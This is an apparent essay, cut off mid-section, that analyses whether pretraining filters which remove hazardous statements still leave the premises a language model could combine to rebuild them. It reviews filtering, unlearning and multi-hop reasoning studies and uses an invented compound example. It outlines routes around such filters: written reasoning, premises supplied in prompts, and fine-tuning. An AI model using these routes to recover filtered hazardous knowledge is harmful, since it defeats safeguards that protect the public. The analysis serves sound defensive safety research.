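# How long a pretraining filter can rely on language models failing to combine facts they know

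## What does the defence assume?

A pretraining filter removes documents or passages from the text on which a developer first trains a language model. Developers use such filters to keep hazardous knowledge, chiefly about weapons, out of their models. A filter can remove every sentence that states a hazardous fact and still leave the separate facts from which it follows. The filter then protects people only as long as the model fails to combine those facts.

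A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the developer runs the program over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, on trillions of tokens, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The facts that a model learns this way and stores in its weights are its parametric knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) lists two other sources of information for a model: the prompt, which is the text that a user or another program gives it, and sources it can retrieve, for instance with a search tool. A pretraining filter acts only on parametric knowledge. Developers apply it before post-training,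 the later stages in which they teach a model to follow instructions, to refuse some requests and, in many recent models, to reason at length before answering.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for harmfulness with a classifier, a small language model they had trained on labelled examples. They deleted the documents above a threshold and pretrained new models from scratch on the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. They aimed to remove the whole subject, but a developer could probably use the method to cut one sentence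 from a textbook and keep the rest of the page.

How much of a subject the filter removes matters more than the size of the unit it removes. A topic filter removes whole documents on a hazardous subject, including many of the supporting facts. An explicit-statement filter removes only the passages that state the hazardous fact outright. Real filters can fall anywhere between the two, and the closer a filter is to the explicit-statement kind, the more it relies on the model failing to combine the facts that remain.

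### One fact out, two facts in

As an invented example, suppose the hazardous fact is that compound K needs catalyst C. The training text also contains "compound K is made by process P", perhaps in a history of the chemical industry, and "process P needs catalyst C", in an engineering manual. Neither sentence looks alarming. An explicit-statement filter deletes every passage that says K needs C but keeps these two sentences, which are the premises from which the removed statement follows.

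Now someone asks the model, "Which catalyst does the process that makes compound K need?" This is a two-hop question, meaning that its answer needs two facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. The model has to get from K to P and from P to C. Process P is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes each relation as a function from one entity to another. If r₀ means "is made by" and r₁ means "needs the catalyst", then r₀(K) = P and r₁(P) = C, so r₁(r₀(K)) = C. Longer chains work the same way, and a question with k hops has k − 1 bridge entities.

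A model could get to C by latent composition, which means combining the stored facts inside the network and answering "C" without writing any intermediate step. It could also use written composition, which means writing "K is made by P, and P needs C" before concluding that K needs C. The reasoning text before the answer is the model's chain of thought. Once the model has written P, it can read P back as input, so it never has to make both look-ups in one go. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". Models can answer it by first writing that the performer is John Lennon, but they frequently fail when they have to name Yoko Ono immediately.

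A model can give the right answer without composing facts. If a supplier's price list in the training text names K and C side by side, the model may have learned to associate the two, and could then answer without using process P. Such shortcuts inflate the score when a researcher is trying to measure composition. They also matter to the developer, because the model still gives an answer that the filter was meant to prevent.

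### Why leave the premises in?

The obvious repair is to delete a premise as well. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) worked out what that would take in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They study unlearning, which tries to remove a fact from a model after training, but the same logic applies. They treat knowledge as a set of facts and a set of rules, and define the deductive closure as everything one can derive from the facts by applying the rules until nothing new appears. For the invented case, the rule would be that if X is made by Y, and Y needs catalyst Z, then X needs Z. Removal is superficial if the deleted fact is still in the deductive closure of the remaining facts, and deep if it is not. In their example, if the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child is deleted, but the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross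 are kept, anyone can work out the deleted fact again.

By this standard, an explicit-statement filter is superficial by design. To make it deep, the developer would have to break every derivation of "K needs C". Deleting either premise breaks the derivation through P, but if a second process, Q, also makes K and needs C, the developer has to break that derivation too. Facts in a real corpus have many such connections. Even in the small test world that Wu and colleagues built, with 100 fictitious people and 48 rules, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of deletions for more than half of the facts.

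Removing the component facts would also remove harmless knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues show this with animals. Suppose a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who wants a model that cannot reason about tigers can delete the concept of a tiger, but has to leave "big" and "striped" because the model needs them for zebras. Likewise, the fact that process P needs catalyst C may matter for every harmless product that P makes. Shumailov and colleagues also note that the best result any unlearning method could reach is a model that never saw the unwanted material, and that even such a model keeps the pieces from which to rebuild it. Their objection therefore applies to filtering as directly as to unlearning. Two years later, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*: a fact that a model no longer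 recalls directly can often be recovered through multi-hop reasoning over related knowledge.

### The argument, step by step

So the developer leaves the premises in and relies on an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. The filter removes every passage in the training text that states "K needs C".
2. The model therefore never reads the removed statement in pretraining, and can produce it only by working it out from other things.
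3. The premises stay in the training text, and the model learns both of them.
4. A model that knows both premises will not produce the conclusion. (This is the empirical claim about present models.)
5. So the model will not tell anyone that K needs C.

Step 1 can fail. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that target knowledge may survive in paraphrases, aliases and equivalent descriptions after direct expressions of it are removed. For example, a page that refers to K by a trade name might slip through. This is a fault in the filter, which the developer can work on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on filtered text, and in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) they expect better classification to be a tractable engineering problem. More careful filtering also helps with shortcuts, which cause problems for step 2.

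Step 4 is a different sort of claim because it is based on how language models have behaved in experiments. Logic doesn't support it, since the premises entail the conclusion, and it doesn't describe anything the filter does. In some of these experiments, Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of invented facts separately and found that their direct answers were no better than chance, although the same paper also records successes under other conditions. People who build filters can't control whether the next model will behave the same way, and developers have strong commercial reasons to want models that are better at combining what they know.

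The claim also has to cover inferences from more than two facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a developer who redacts every instance of a fact F but leaves implicit evidence about F scattered over many documents. Any two of those documents may be too little to establish F, so the model would have to infer it from many. A model in one of the paper's experiments did something similar when it identified an unnamed city as Paris after training on its distances from other cities. This is induction from many observations, whereas the K, P, C case is deduction from two premises. A model that is bad at one might be passable at the other, so a filter works only if step 4 is true of both.

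### Three routes back to the removed statement

Step 4 does not specify how a model might produce the conclusion. A model could do so in three ways: through latent composition, through written composition, or from facts supplied in the prompt. The assumption covers only latent composition.

In latent composition, the model answers "C" straight away when asked for the catalyst. Models have failed at this, and any strength the defence has comes from that failure.

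The models that Balesni and colleagues tested failed when they had to answer directly, but reached good accuracy on questions they had not seen before when they could reason step by step. So step 4 is probably false as worded for a model that writes out its reasoning. However, such a model writes down process P before it reaches C, so a second system might notice P in the chain of thought and stop the answer. That could be a decent defence, but it is separate from the filter, and it works only if the second system reads the chain of thought and the chain of thought shows what the model is doing.

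A prompt can supply facts in several ways. It may contain the removed statement itself, for example when a search tool returns a page with the fact that K needs C. O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this with 1,000 biology questions, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The prompt may instead contain both premises, which Balesni and colleagues found models can combine even without a chain of thought. Or the user may already know that process P makes K and ask only which catalyst P needs. This one-hop question is about an ordinary fact that the filter deliberately left in, so the model doesn't have to combine facts.

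O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little on this last route if a search tool can find the dangerous information, because a person could use the tool without the model. That seems right for the removed statement but less right for the premises, since a person working alone might not have been able to find the history and the manual and see that the two belong together.

Step 4 should therefore read "a model that knows both premises will not combine them latently". Step 5 then follows only for a model that answers directly, with no written reasoning and no help from the prompt. This is much narrower than "the model will not tell anyone". A developer who wants that broader conclusion needs other safeguards to cover written reasoning and help from the prompt.

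### Why the question is "how long"

For a single finished model, a test could in principle settle whether the filter works by checking whether the model combines the premises left in its training text to reach the statement the developer removed. The developer fixed that text before pretraining began, so changing the filter afterwards means pretraining again.

Developers can reuse the word lists, classifiers and thresholds that make up a filter when they train later models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes using safety classifiers to filter hazardous material out of that model's data. OpenAI reports that a year later it reused GPT-4o's pretraining filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material when it trained gpt-oss. It then taught the gpt-oss models to reason in a chain of thought, with methods similar to those it used for its reasoning model o3. On problems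 from a mathematics competition, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per problem.

The filter stayed the same while the models behind it got much more practice at written composition.

This shows that developers reuse filtering recipes, but not that this particular recipe depends on models failing to combine facts, because OpenAI has not published what it removes. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that mention filtering gave precise details of what they had filtered or how they had judged the result. Developers also don't always reuse a recipe. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini did not have the same reduction in biology-related data as gpt-oss, so outsiders can infer little about a developer's other models from a filter on one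 of them.

Developers can also build several models from one filtered model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on a filtered corpus. Its developers trained a separate safety model from the resulting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and later merged its abilities with those of a model that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward). Later training had to build on the results of the initial filtering. The developers plan "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future filtering. More tailored filters may spare more harmless text, and they may also leave more premises in the corpus.

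It is still unclear how a filtering recipe carries over to stronger models. O'Brien and colleagues name scaling trends for filtering as future work, which might let developers estimate how well a filter will work as models become more capable. The answer matters most for models with open weights. OpenAI treats pretraining filters for GPT-4o as an additional layer and does most of its effective testing and mitigation after pretraining, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can add another layer if one fails. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add mitigations to gpt-oss or revoke access once the weights are released. If step 4 turns out to be wrong for an open-weight model, or becomes wrong after someone else trains it further, the developer can't withdraw the model.

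## How far do existing filters depend on this failure?

The filters that researchers have described in detail target whole subjects, so they delete many premises along with the hazardous statements. They probably depend less on the model failing to combine facts than a filter that removes only explicit hazardous statements would, but how much less is unclear because the main studies of filtering were not designed to measure this.

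A filter's technique doesn't determine how much it removes. *Position* (2026) points out, in discussing how censors could misuse filters, that keyword lists and website blocklists can easily remove specific facts or historical events. Filters built on language models can remove more abstract concepts, but a long enough keyword list can also remove most of a subject.

### A keyword list that removed a subject

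O'Brien and colleagues used a list like this to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of their models. They worked with proxy knowledge, which means facts closely related to the dangerous ones but fairly harmless in themselves. To build the list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subject. They then dropped the terms too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

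The first stage of their filter flags every document that contains two or more of these terms. In the second stage, a classifier checks the flagged documents and keeps those it scores as harmless. The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the list flags, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. The weak filter uses the list alone for most of pretraining and adds the classifier only for the annealing data, a final portion of the training text with a larger share of scientific and instructional material.

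The list contains terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. Even with the classifier, the filter deleted a programmer's question about protecting compiled code and a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut short.

This bluntness helps against recombination. The list deletes documents for their vocabulary, whether or not they state a hazardous fact, so it also catches premises that share the subject's vocabulary. Premises written in another field's vocabulary can remain in the data. In the invented example, a list of terms about compound K might catch the history of the chemical industry but miss the engineering manual.

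O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the training text to make up for what the filter had removed. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge, after removing 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they did not show the model the options and compared the probabilities it assigned to the four possible answers. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

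| Model | Annealing documents removed | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | Average on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Weak filter | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |

The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. The researchers caution that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, and that the real obstacle may be collecting good text to train on.

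Newer work makes filtered knowledge harder to relearn by adding to the filter. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as its stand-in and interleaved ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

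### What the scores say about recombination

A model could score low on WMDP-Bio because the filter removed the premises, or because some premises survived and the model failed to combine them. No experiment by O'Brien and colleagues distinguishes between these explanations.

The tests also gave the models little opportunity to combine facts. The benchmark measures factual knowledge, and the models had no formal instruction training. The version with hidden options compares the probabilities of finished answers, so the models can't combine facts in writing before answering. A stronger model that reasoned at length over the same filtered text might do better, or it might not, because the filter has removed the facts it would need to combine.

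The strong-filter model still scored ten points above chance when the options were shown. Facts the filter missed, clues in the options and inference from ordinary biology could all have contributed. Clues in the options seem the most likely explanation, since the same model fell to chance when the options were hidden, but this is a guess.

The fine-tuning experiment also leaves open how far the filter depends on models failing to combine facts. The researchers trained the models on text about the whole subject, including the conclusions, so the result shows how slowly a filtered model relearns it. Someone who wanted a model to combine facts it already knows might need to supply only one missing premise, and the experiment doesn't show how much training that would take.

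The filtered models succeeded when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This result is more informative, though the models only had to find the answer, not derive it. Filtering had evidently left them able to understand text on the unwanted subject, and a model with that ability may also be able to use premises from a prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models much worse at using the passage. No combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

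O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with an extra-weak filter, which they made by raising the classifier's threshold so that it removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. This filter must leave far more premises in the data than the strong one. Comparing models trained with each filter on questions that need several facts would give direct evidence about recombination, but the extra-weak model was not among the eleven in their main tests.

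Rathi and Radford offer some indirect evidence. They removed medicine from the training text but tried to keep biology, which contains premises for many medical facts. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology. So these models apparently did not infer much medicine from the biology they had learned. This only weakly supports the assumption behind explicit-statement filters, because many medical exam questions, such as which drug doctors try first, can't be answered from biology alone, and models this small are poor at reasoning.

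### Larger models, and what the laboratories publish

The same study, by Rathi and Radford, is one of the few to examine how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After filtering of single tokens, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering of whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still cites this as the most relevant work on scaling. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models, but all of one size, so their results cannot show a trend.

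The figure of 7,000 measures the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one, and that gap can widen while both improve. Rathi and Radford report that the filtered models have a smaller scaling exponent on medical text, so their predictions improve more slowly as computation grows. The figure is also based on how well the models predict text. A model could remain bad at predicting medical articles and still learn to derive a particular conclusion from two facts it knows.

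Anthropic has published one of the fuller accounts among the laboratories. Chen and colleagues evaluated their classifiers using answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as examples of harmless text. A filter that does well on this test leaves ordinary chemistry and biology in the corpus, and that text would contain many premises. Such a filter probably relies more on the model's failure to combine facts than the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues does.

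Its effect was also smaller. At the threshold Anthropic chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. They also found that a classifier's score in testing was a poor guide to its value in a filter. The classifier that did best on their synthetic test documents slightly raised the model's score on harmful questions when they added it as a second filtering step, perhaps because real pretraining documents differ from synthetic ones.

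Filtering is now common among frontier developers, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as examples. But "filtering" can mean removing very different kinds of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* names personal data and "not safe for work" content as categories its filter handles. Removing those doesn't remove the premises from which a model could infer a hazardous scientific fact.

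### Cutting every route

A filter stops relying on this failure once it is "deep", a term Wu and colleagues defined for unlearning. Let T be the set of facts in the training text, D the facts that the filter deletes, and R the rules of inference. The filter is deep if "K needs C" is not in Ω(T∖D, R), the deductive closure of the remaining facts under R. D is minimal if restoring any one of the deleted facts would make "K needs C" deducible again.

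Suppose that the filter has already deleted every direct statement that K needs C, and that three routes to it remain:

```
K --is made by--> P --needs--> C
K --is made by--> Q --needs--> C
K --belongs to--> family F --is made by--> S --needs--> C
```

The graph has seven facts on three routes to the conclusion. No fact lies on two routes, so the filter has to delete at least three, one from each route. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to choose them. A filter that breaks only two routes fails by this standard, because the conclusion still follows from the third.

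The routes are harder to break when they are connected. Suppose the corpus also states that Q is a variant of P, and a variant needs the same catalyst as the original. A developer who deletes "K is made by P" and "Q needs C" then breaks only the first route, because the model can work out "Q needs C" again from the facts that P needs C and that Q is a variant of P. Three of the 12 choices fail for this reason. The search procedure of Wu and colleagues handles this by checking whether other facts imply each fact it deletes. In their small world of family relations, removing one fact for good could take more than ten deletions.

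The choices also differ in how many harmless products they affect. Suppose P makes 40 harmless products, Q makes 15 and S makes 25, with no overlap, and 11 of S's products belong to family F. For each deletion, the table shows how many of these 80 products have a catalyst the model could no longer work out.

| Deleted fact | Harmless products affected |
|---|---|
| K is made by P | 0 |
| P needs C | 40 |
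| K is made by Q | 0 |
| Q needs C | 15 |
| K belongs to family F | 0 |
| F is made by S | 11 |
| S needs C | 25 |

Deleting the three facts next to C affects all 80 products, but deleting the three next to K affects none of them. Deleting the facts next to K removes everything about how K is made, so it amounts to a topic filter for K. This may be why topic filters do so little damage to general benchmarks.

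The smaller cut leaves "P needs C" in the training text, so a model can still give that fact to anyone who knows to ask about P directly. Preventing that requires cutting next to C, which loses information about all 80 products. The smaller cut also loses useful information if K has ordinary uses, because people would then have good reasons to ask how manufacturers make it.

### Real graphs are larger

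Wang and colleagues looked for such routes among facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels. For each of two models with around 30 billion parameters, they chose the 100 facts with the most routes. Their reference graph held 3,197 routes for one model and 2,794 for the other, Gemma4-31B-Base, or about 30 per fact. They also searched for routes by questioning the models and reading candidate names from their internal layers. In Gemma4-31B-Base, they found 1,376 valid routes this way, about half as many as in the reference graph. Designing a filter is harder because the developer must find the routes in the training text before the model exists.

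The team then compared two ways of unlearning. In Gemma4-31B-Base, one method broke nearly all the routes when it targeted every supporting fact found, scoring 0.999 out of 1. But the model's answers stayed the same on only 0.196 of nearby facts, compared with 0.926 when the method removed only the target facts. Targeting a minimum cut, the smallest set of facts that touches every known route, kept that share at 0.844 but scored only 0.583 for breaking routes. The same method with a minimum cut did better on both measures in the other model, Qwen3.5-27B, scoring 0.883 for breaking routes and 0.891 for preserving nearby facts.

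As the number of target facts in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 50 to 200, the average score for breaking routes fell from 0.99 to 0.73. This decline may matter more than the result for any single fact, because a hazardous subject contains many statements that a developer would want to protect.

Wu and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in smaller models. Even for a single target, none of the four unlearning methods they tried removed at least 80% of a minimal set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. The damage fell mostly on neighbouring knowledge. With one method, the two larger models kept over 80% of biographical facts, such as people's jobs, but only about 60% of other family relations.

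These losses occur partly because unlearning changes weights that also store other facts. A filter avoids that problem because the model never learns the deleted text. But documents contain many facts, so to remove "P needs C", a document filter also has to delete the rest of the engineering manual, along with every other document that mentions the fact. Token filtering would help if a classifier could recognise the sentence stating the fact.

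Removing enough facts to block every strict deduction of a target fact may not be enough, because a filter that does only this would leave many ways to guess it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still knows that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites form craters too, but most people would guess correctly, and a model might as well.

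### The price of a wider filter

So far, wide filters seem to have done little harm to general performance and required little extra computation. O'Brien and colleagues found that their strong filter lowered the average score on general benchmarks by about half a point, while the weak one did slightly better than no filter. They warn that removing so much text may still affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. Their two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation for training.

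Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did harm mainly in chemistry and biology, the fields most likely to contain the facts that combine into a chemical or biological hazard. A filter that removed more material from these fields to block more routes to a hazard would therefore do its damage where legitimate demand is strongest.

Losing text may also matter more as developers run short of data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and finds that, with enough computation and a limited supply of data, using no filter can work best. Safety filters have a different purpose, but large models may get some use out of text that a developer would now delete without much thought.

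Developers have some ways to reduce the loss of useful knowledge. One is to filter widely and give the knowledge back to some users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could give it access to a database of dual-use knowledge when it serves trusted users. Another is to train the model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete. As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes, this can produce two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without. But deleting those parameters removes only the knowledge stored there. If "P needs C" counts as ordinary engineering, the model will store it elsewhere and keep it, so the developer still has to decide which premises belong to the hazardous subject.

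## How completely do models fail to combine facts learned separately?

A developer who leaves premises in the training text needs to know how often a model will combine them. Researchers have mostly measured this with invented facts, because with real ones they can rarely rule out that the answer appeared in the training text. When a model learns two invented facts in separate documents and has to answer without written reasoning, it fails almost completely. It fails less often when one of the facts is real. The main experiments don't exactly reproduce the case a filter creates, where two real facts stay in the training text and their conclusion is removed.

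To reproduce the situation a pretraining filter creates, researchers would have to train a large model from scratch on ordinary text that contains both premises, in different documents, and never states the conclusion. They would then ask the model for the conclusion without letting it write out intermediate steps. Each of the main experiments differs from this design in some way, which limits what a developer can conclude from the result.

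### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question for this chain is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" To give models practice at combining facts, they trained them on both single facts and the two-hop question for 450 of the chains, with the question answered both directly and with the steps written out. For the other 243, they trained the models on only the single facts, to test whether they could combine facts about new people. Each question and answer came in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

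The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four learned the individual facts and did well on the 243 new questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. The researchers had even restricted Llama's and Qwen's output to cities that were the right answer to some question in the test, so those two models only had to pick from a list.

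A model might give the right city more probability without ranking it first, and accuracy alone could miss this partial success. The researchers therefore also measured the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives the right answer. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right answers was about the same as on answers shuffled at random among the questions, so neither model had even a weak link between Russ and Showing.

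In a further variant, Balesni and colleagues left out all the two-hop examples and trained Llama 3 8B only on single facts. This is closer to what a filter does to compound K, since facts about K would appear in the training data only as separate premises. Direct answers stayed at chance, and accuracy with written steps dropped sharply. A developer shouldn't count on that drop, because current reasoning models have already been trained to combine facts in written steps on many other subjects.

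In these experiments, as in a filtered model's training data, the premises appear in separate documents and the conclusion appears in none. But the models learned the facts through fine-tuning, from question-and-answer pairs in a few set patterns. Hay also appeared in the training data only as Russ's spouse and as coming from Showing. Process P, by contrast, might appear in manuals, patents and exam questions, and the model would know a good deal about it. Balesni and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can substitute for pretraining because both produce some of the same quirks. For instance, models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, whichever way they learned it. Their later results make this argument less convincing.

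### Facts in the same document

The failure was less complete when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. When Balesni and colleagues repeated the experiment this way with Llama 3 8B, the model's direct answers on new chains were better than chance.

Adding the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts did little harm, but adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for random answers.

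Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document lets the model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, because it sees the two names together. If so, the model may not be composing the facts at all, but the result is a problem for a developer either way. Suppose one paragraph of a page explains that process P makes compound K, and the next explains that P needs catalyst C. An explicit-statement filter would keep this page because no sentence on it connects K with C, yet the model might still learn the connection from it. Deleting pages that contain both premises would probably prevent this without removing too much else, because the filter could keep every page that contains only one of them.

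### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues worried that facts from fine-tuning might behave differently from facts learned in pretraining, so they built 17 small datasets that connect invented people to real things. In one, Scala is the favourite programming language of a fictional person named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. The model had learned in pretraining who created Scala, so after fine-tuning it on this dataset, the researchers could ask it for the creator of Nadia's favourite language. No text contained that answer before the experiment, so the model could not have recalled it.

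Llama 3 8B, the only model they tested this way, answered about 20% of these questions directly. Accuracy varied widely across the 63 question types. The model had learned more than 99% of the invented facts but knew only about 65% of the real ones. If its correct answers all came from chains in which it knew both facts, it combined the two facts in roughly 31% of those chains (0.20 ÷ 0.65).

An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore do latent composition fairly often. How much this weakens a filter depends on what the developer is protecting. If a person asks for one removed statement, gets a wrong answer four times out of five, and can't tell which answers are right, they gain little. But a filter usually has to protect many statements. A model with an independent 20% chance of composing each of ten statements would have an 89% chance of composing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In practice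 the chances wouldn't be independent, given how much accuracy varied between question types.

The researchers can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. They ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases as causes. They tested only one order, with the invented fact first and the real fact second. In a filtered model both facts would be real, so the 20% figure could be too low or too high for that case.

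### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, removed the doubt about fine-tuning by teaching the facts in pretraining. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer, a place of work, and one friend and one enemy among the others. They then trained models from scratch on five versions of a short biography of each person. The models used OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design and had 124, 354 and 774 million parameters.

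The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, with friends and enemies only within the same group. In the main experiments, the training text included single facts about both groups, but composed facts, such as where a person's friend was born, only about the first. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions, including two-hop questions, about three quarters of the first group. They then tested the models on the remaining quarter and on the whole second group.

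The second group resembles the situation a filter creates, because the model reads the premises in different biographies during pretraining and never reads the conclusion. Without any composed facts in pretraining, the smallest model answered 97% of single-fact questions about this group but only 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about the first group, eight of which included composed facts, and the two-hop score for the second group never rose above 2%. It also stayed within 2% when they repeated the experiment with a model built like Llama 3. The model failed even on questions for which it knew both facts, so gaps in its knowledge don't explain the result.

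This is strong evidence that models can learn facts in pretraining and still be unable to combine them. However, the training text was very different from a real corpus. The baseline had only 60 million distinct tokens, which the model read about 650 times. No text combined facts about the people in the second group. A real corpus would probably contain plenty of text that combines facts about a chemical process, such as sentences about the catalyst used to make some everyday product.

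### Were the successes recall?

For people in the first group, however, the best mixture of training text raised the smallest model's score on two-hop questions to 76%. Karmim and colleagues describe this as transfer to unseen questions, because the fine-tuning data did not include the people in the test.

But the models had probably seen the answers in pretraining. The paper's appendix gives an example of the added text: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." This sentence states the two-hop fact, so a model that remembers it can answer the question without knowing who the friend is. Karmim and colleagues say they left the test people out of fine-tuning, but they don't mention leaving two-hop facts about these people out of pretraining.

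Their other results also fit recall better than composition:

- Three-hop questions about the same people stayed at about 1%. A model that had learned a general way to combine facts might have managed at least some of them.
- When the added sentences always named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"), the score on two-hop questions was only 2%. These sentences contain everything needed to answer, but not in the form of the question.
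- With the best mixture, the model could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, yet it scored 76% on questions that require knowing who that is.
- When the model knew both single facts, it answered 60% of two-hop questions, which is less than its overall score. Knowing the premises should help a model that composes them.

The last two comparisons are less reliable than they look. The 60% figure for friends and enemies is inconsistent with the 99% on single facts that Karmim and colleagues report for the same mixture in their main results, so some of these numbers may come from different runs or scoring methods. The first two comparisons don't have this problem. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text creates associations with particular people "rather than a reusable composition logic".

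So the 76% is only weak evidence about whether models can combine facts, though it is useful for judging filters. If a filter misses a paraphrase of the conclusion, such as "the process behind K needs C", the model will probably learn the conclusion from that paraphrase.

The result for sentences that named the friend also conflicts with the shared-document result of Balesni and colleagues. Having both facts in one document helped Llama 3 8B, but a single sentence containing all three names didn't help here. Llama 3 8B has more than 60 times as many parameters and was trained on far more ordinary text beforehand, and either might explain the difference.

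### Would a larger model do better?

Karmim and colleagues argue that their central claim would also hold for larger models. In their runs, the two-hop score for the second group was 1% at all three model sizes. They also cite Press and colleagues, who found that the compositionality gap persists in models with up to 175 billion parameters. This gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts. Karmim and colleagues attribute the second group's low score to a lack of exposure to composed facts in training, which they say more parameters can't fix.

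The measurements support the argument only weakly. They cover models from 124 to 774 million parameters, a factor of only about six, and a score that stays at the floor over that range can't show where it would begin to rise. A persistent gap also doesn't rule out frequent success. A model that fails on half of the questions has a large gap, but its failures would be a poor basis for a filter. The best support for the claim, though it comes from a 2024 model, is Balesni and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o did no better at combining two invented facts than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

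The argument about exposure is harder to dismiss. Making a model larger might not help if it can combine facts only about things that its training text already combines facts about. Llama 3 8B could often work out who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language, Scala, although no such text mentioned her. Perhaps only the bridge entity needs this exposure, which Scala presumably had. If so, this limit would give a filter little protection, because people tend to write about real bridge entities such as process P.

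Karmim and colleagues don't know whether related facts that occur near each other in the long documents of a real corpus could have the same effect as deliberately composed sentences. A filtered model trains on such documents. Their results are therefore evidence about models with no exposure to composed facts, and a developer would need to show that the filtered model is one of them.

### A withheld fact and many hints

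Models did better in earlier research that tested induction from many scattered hints. *Connecting the Dots* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, and called this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out-of-context" means that the evidence appears only in training, not in the prompt.

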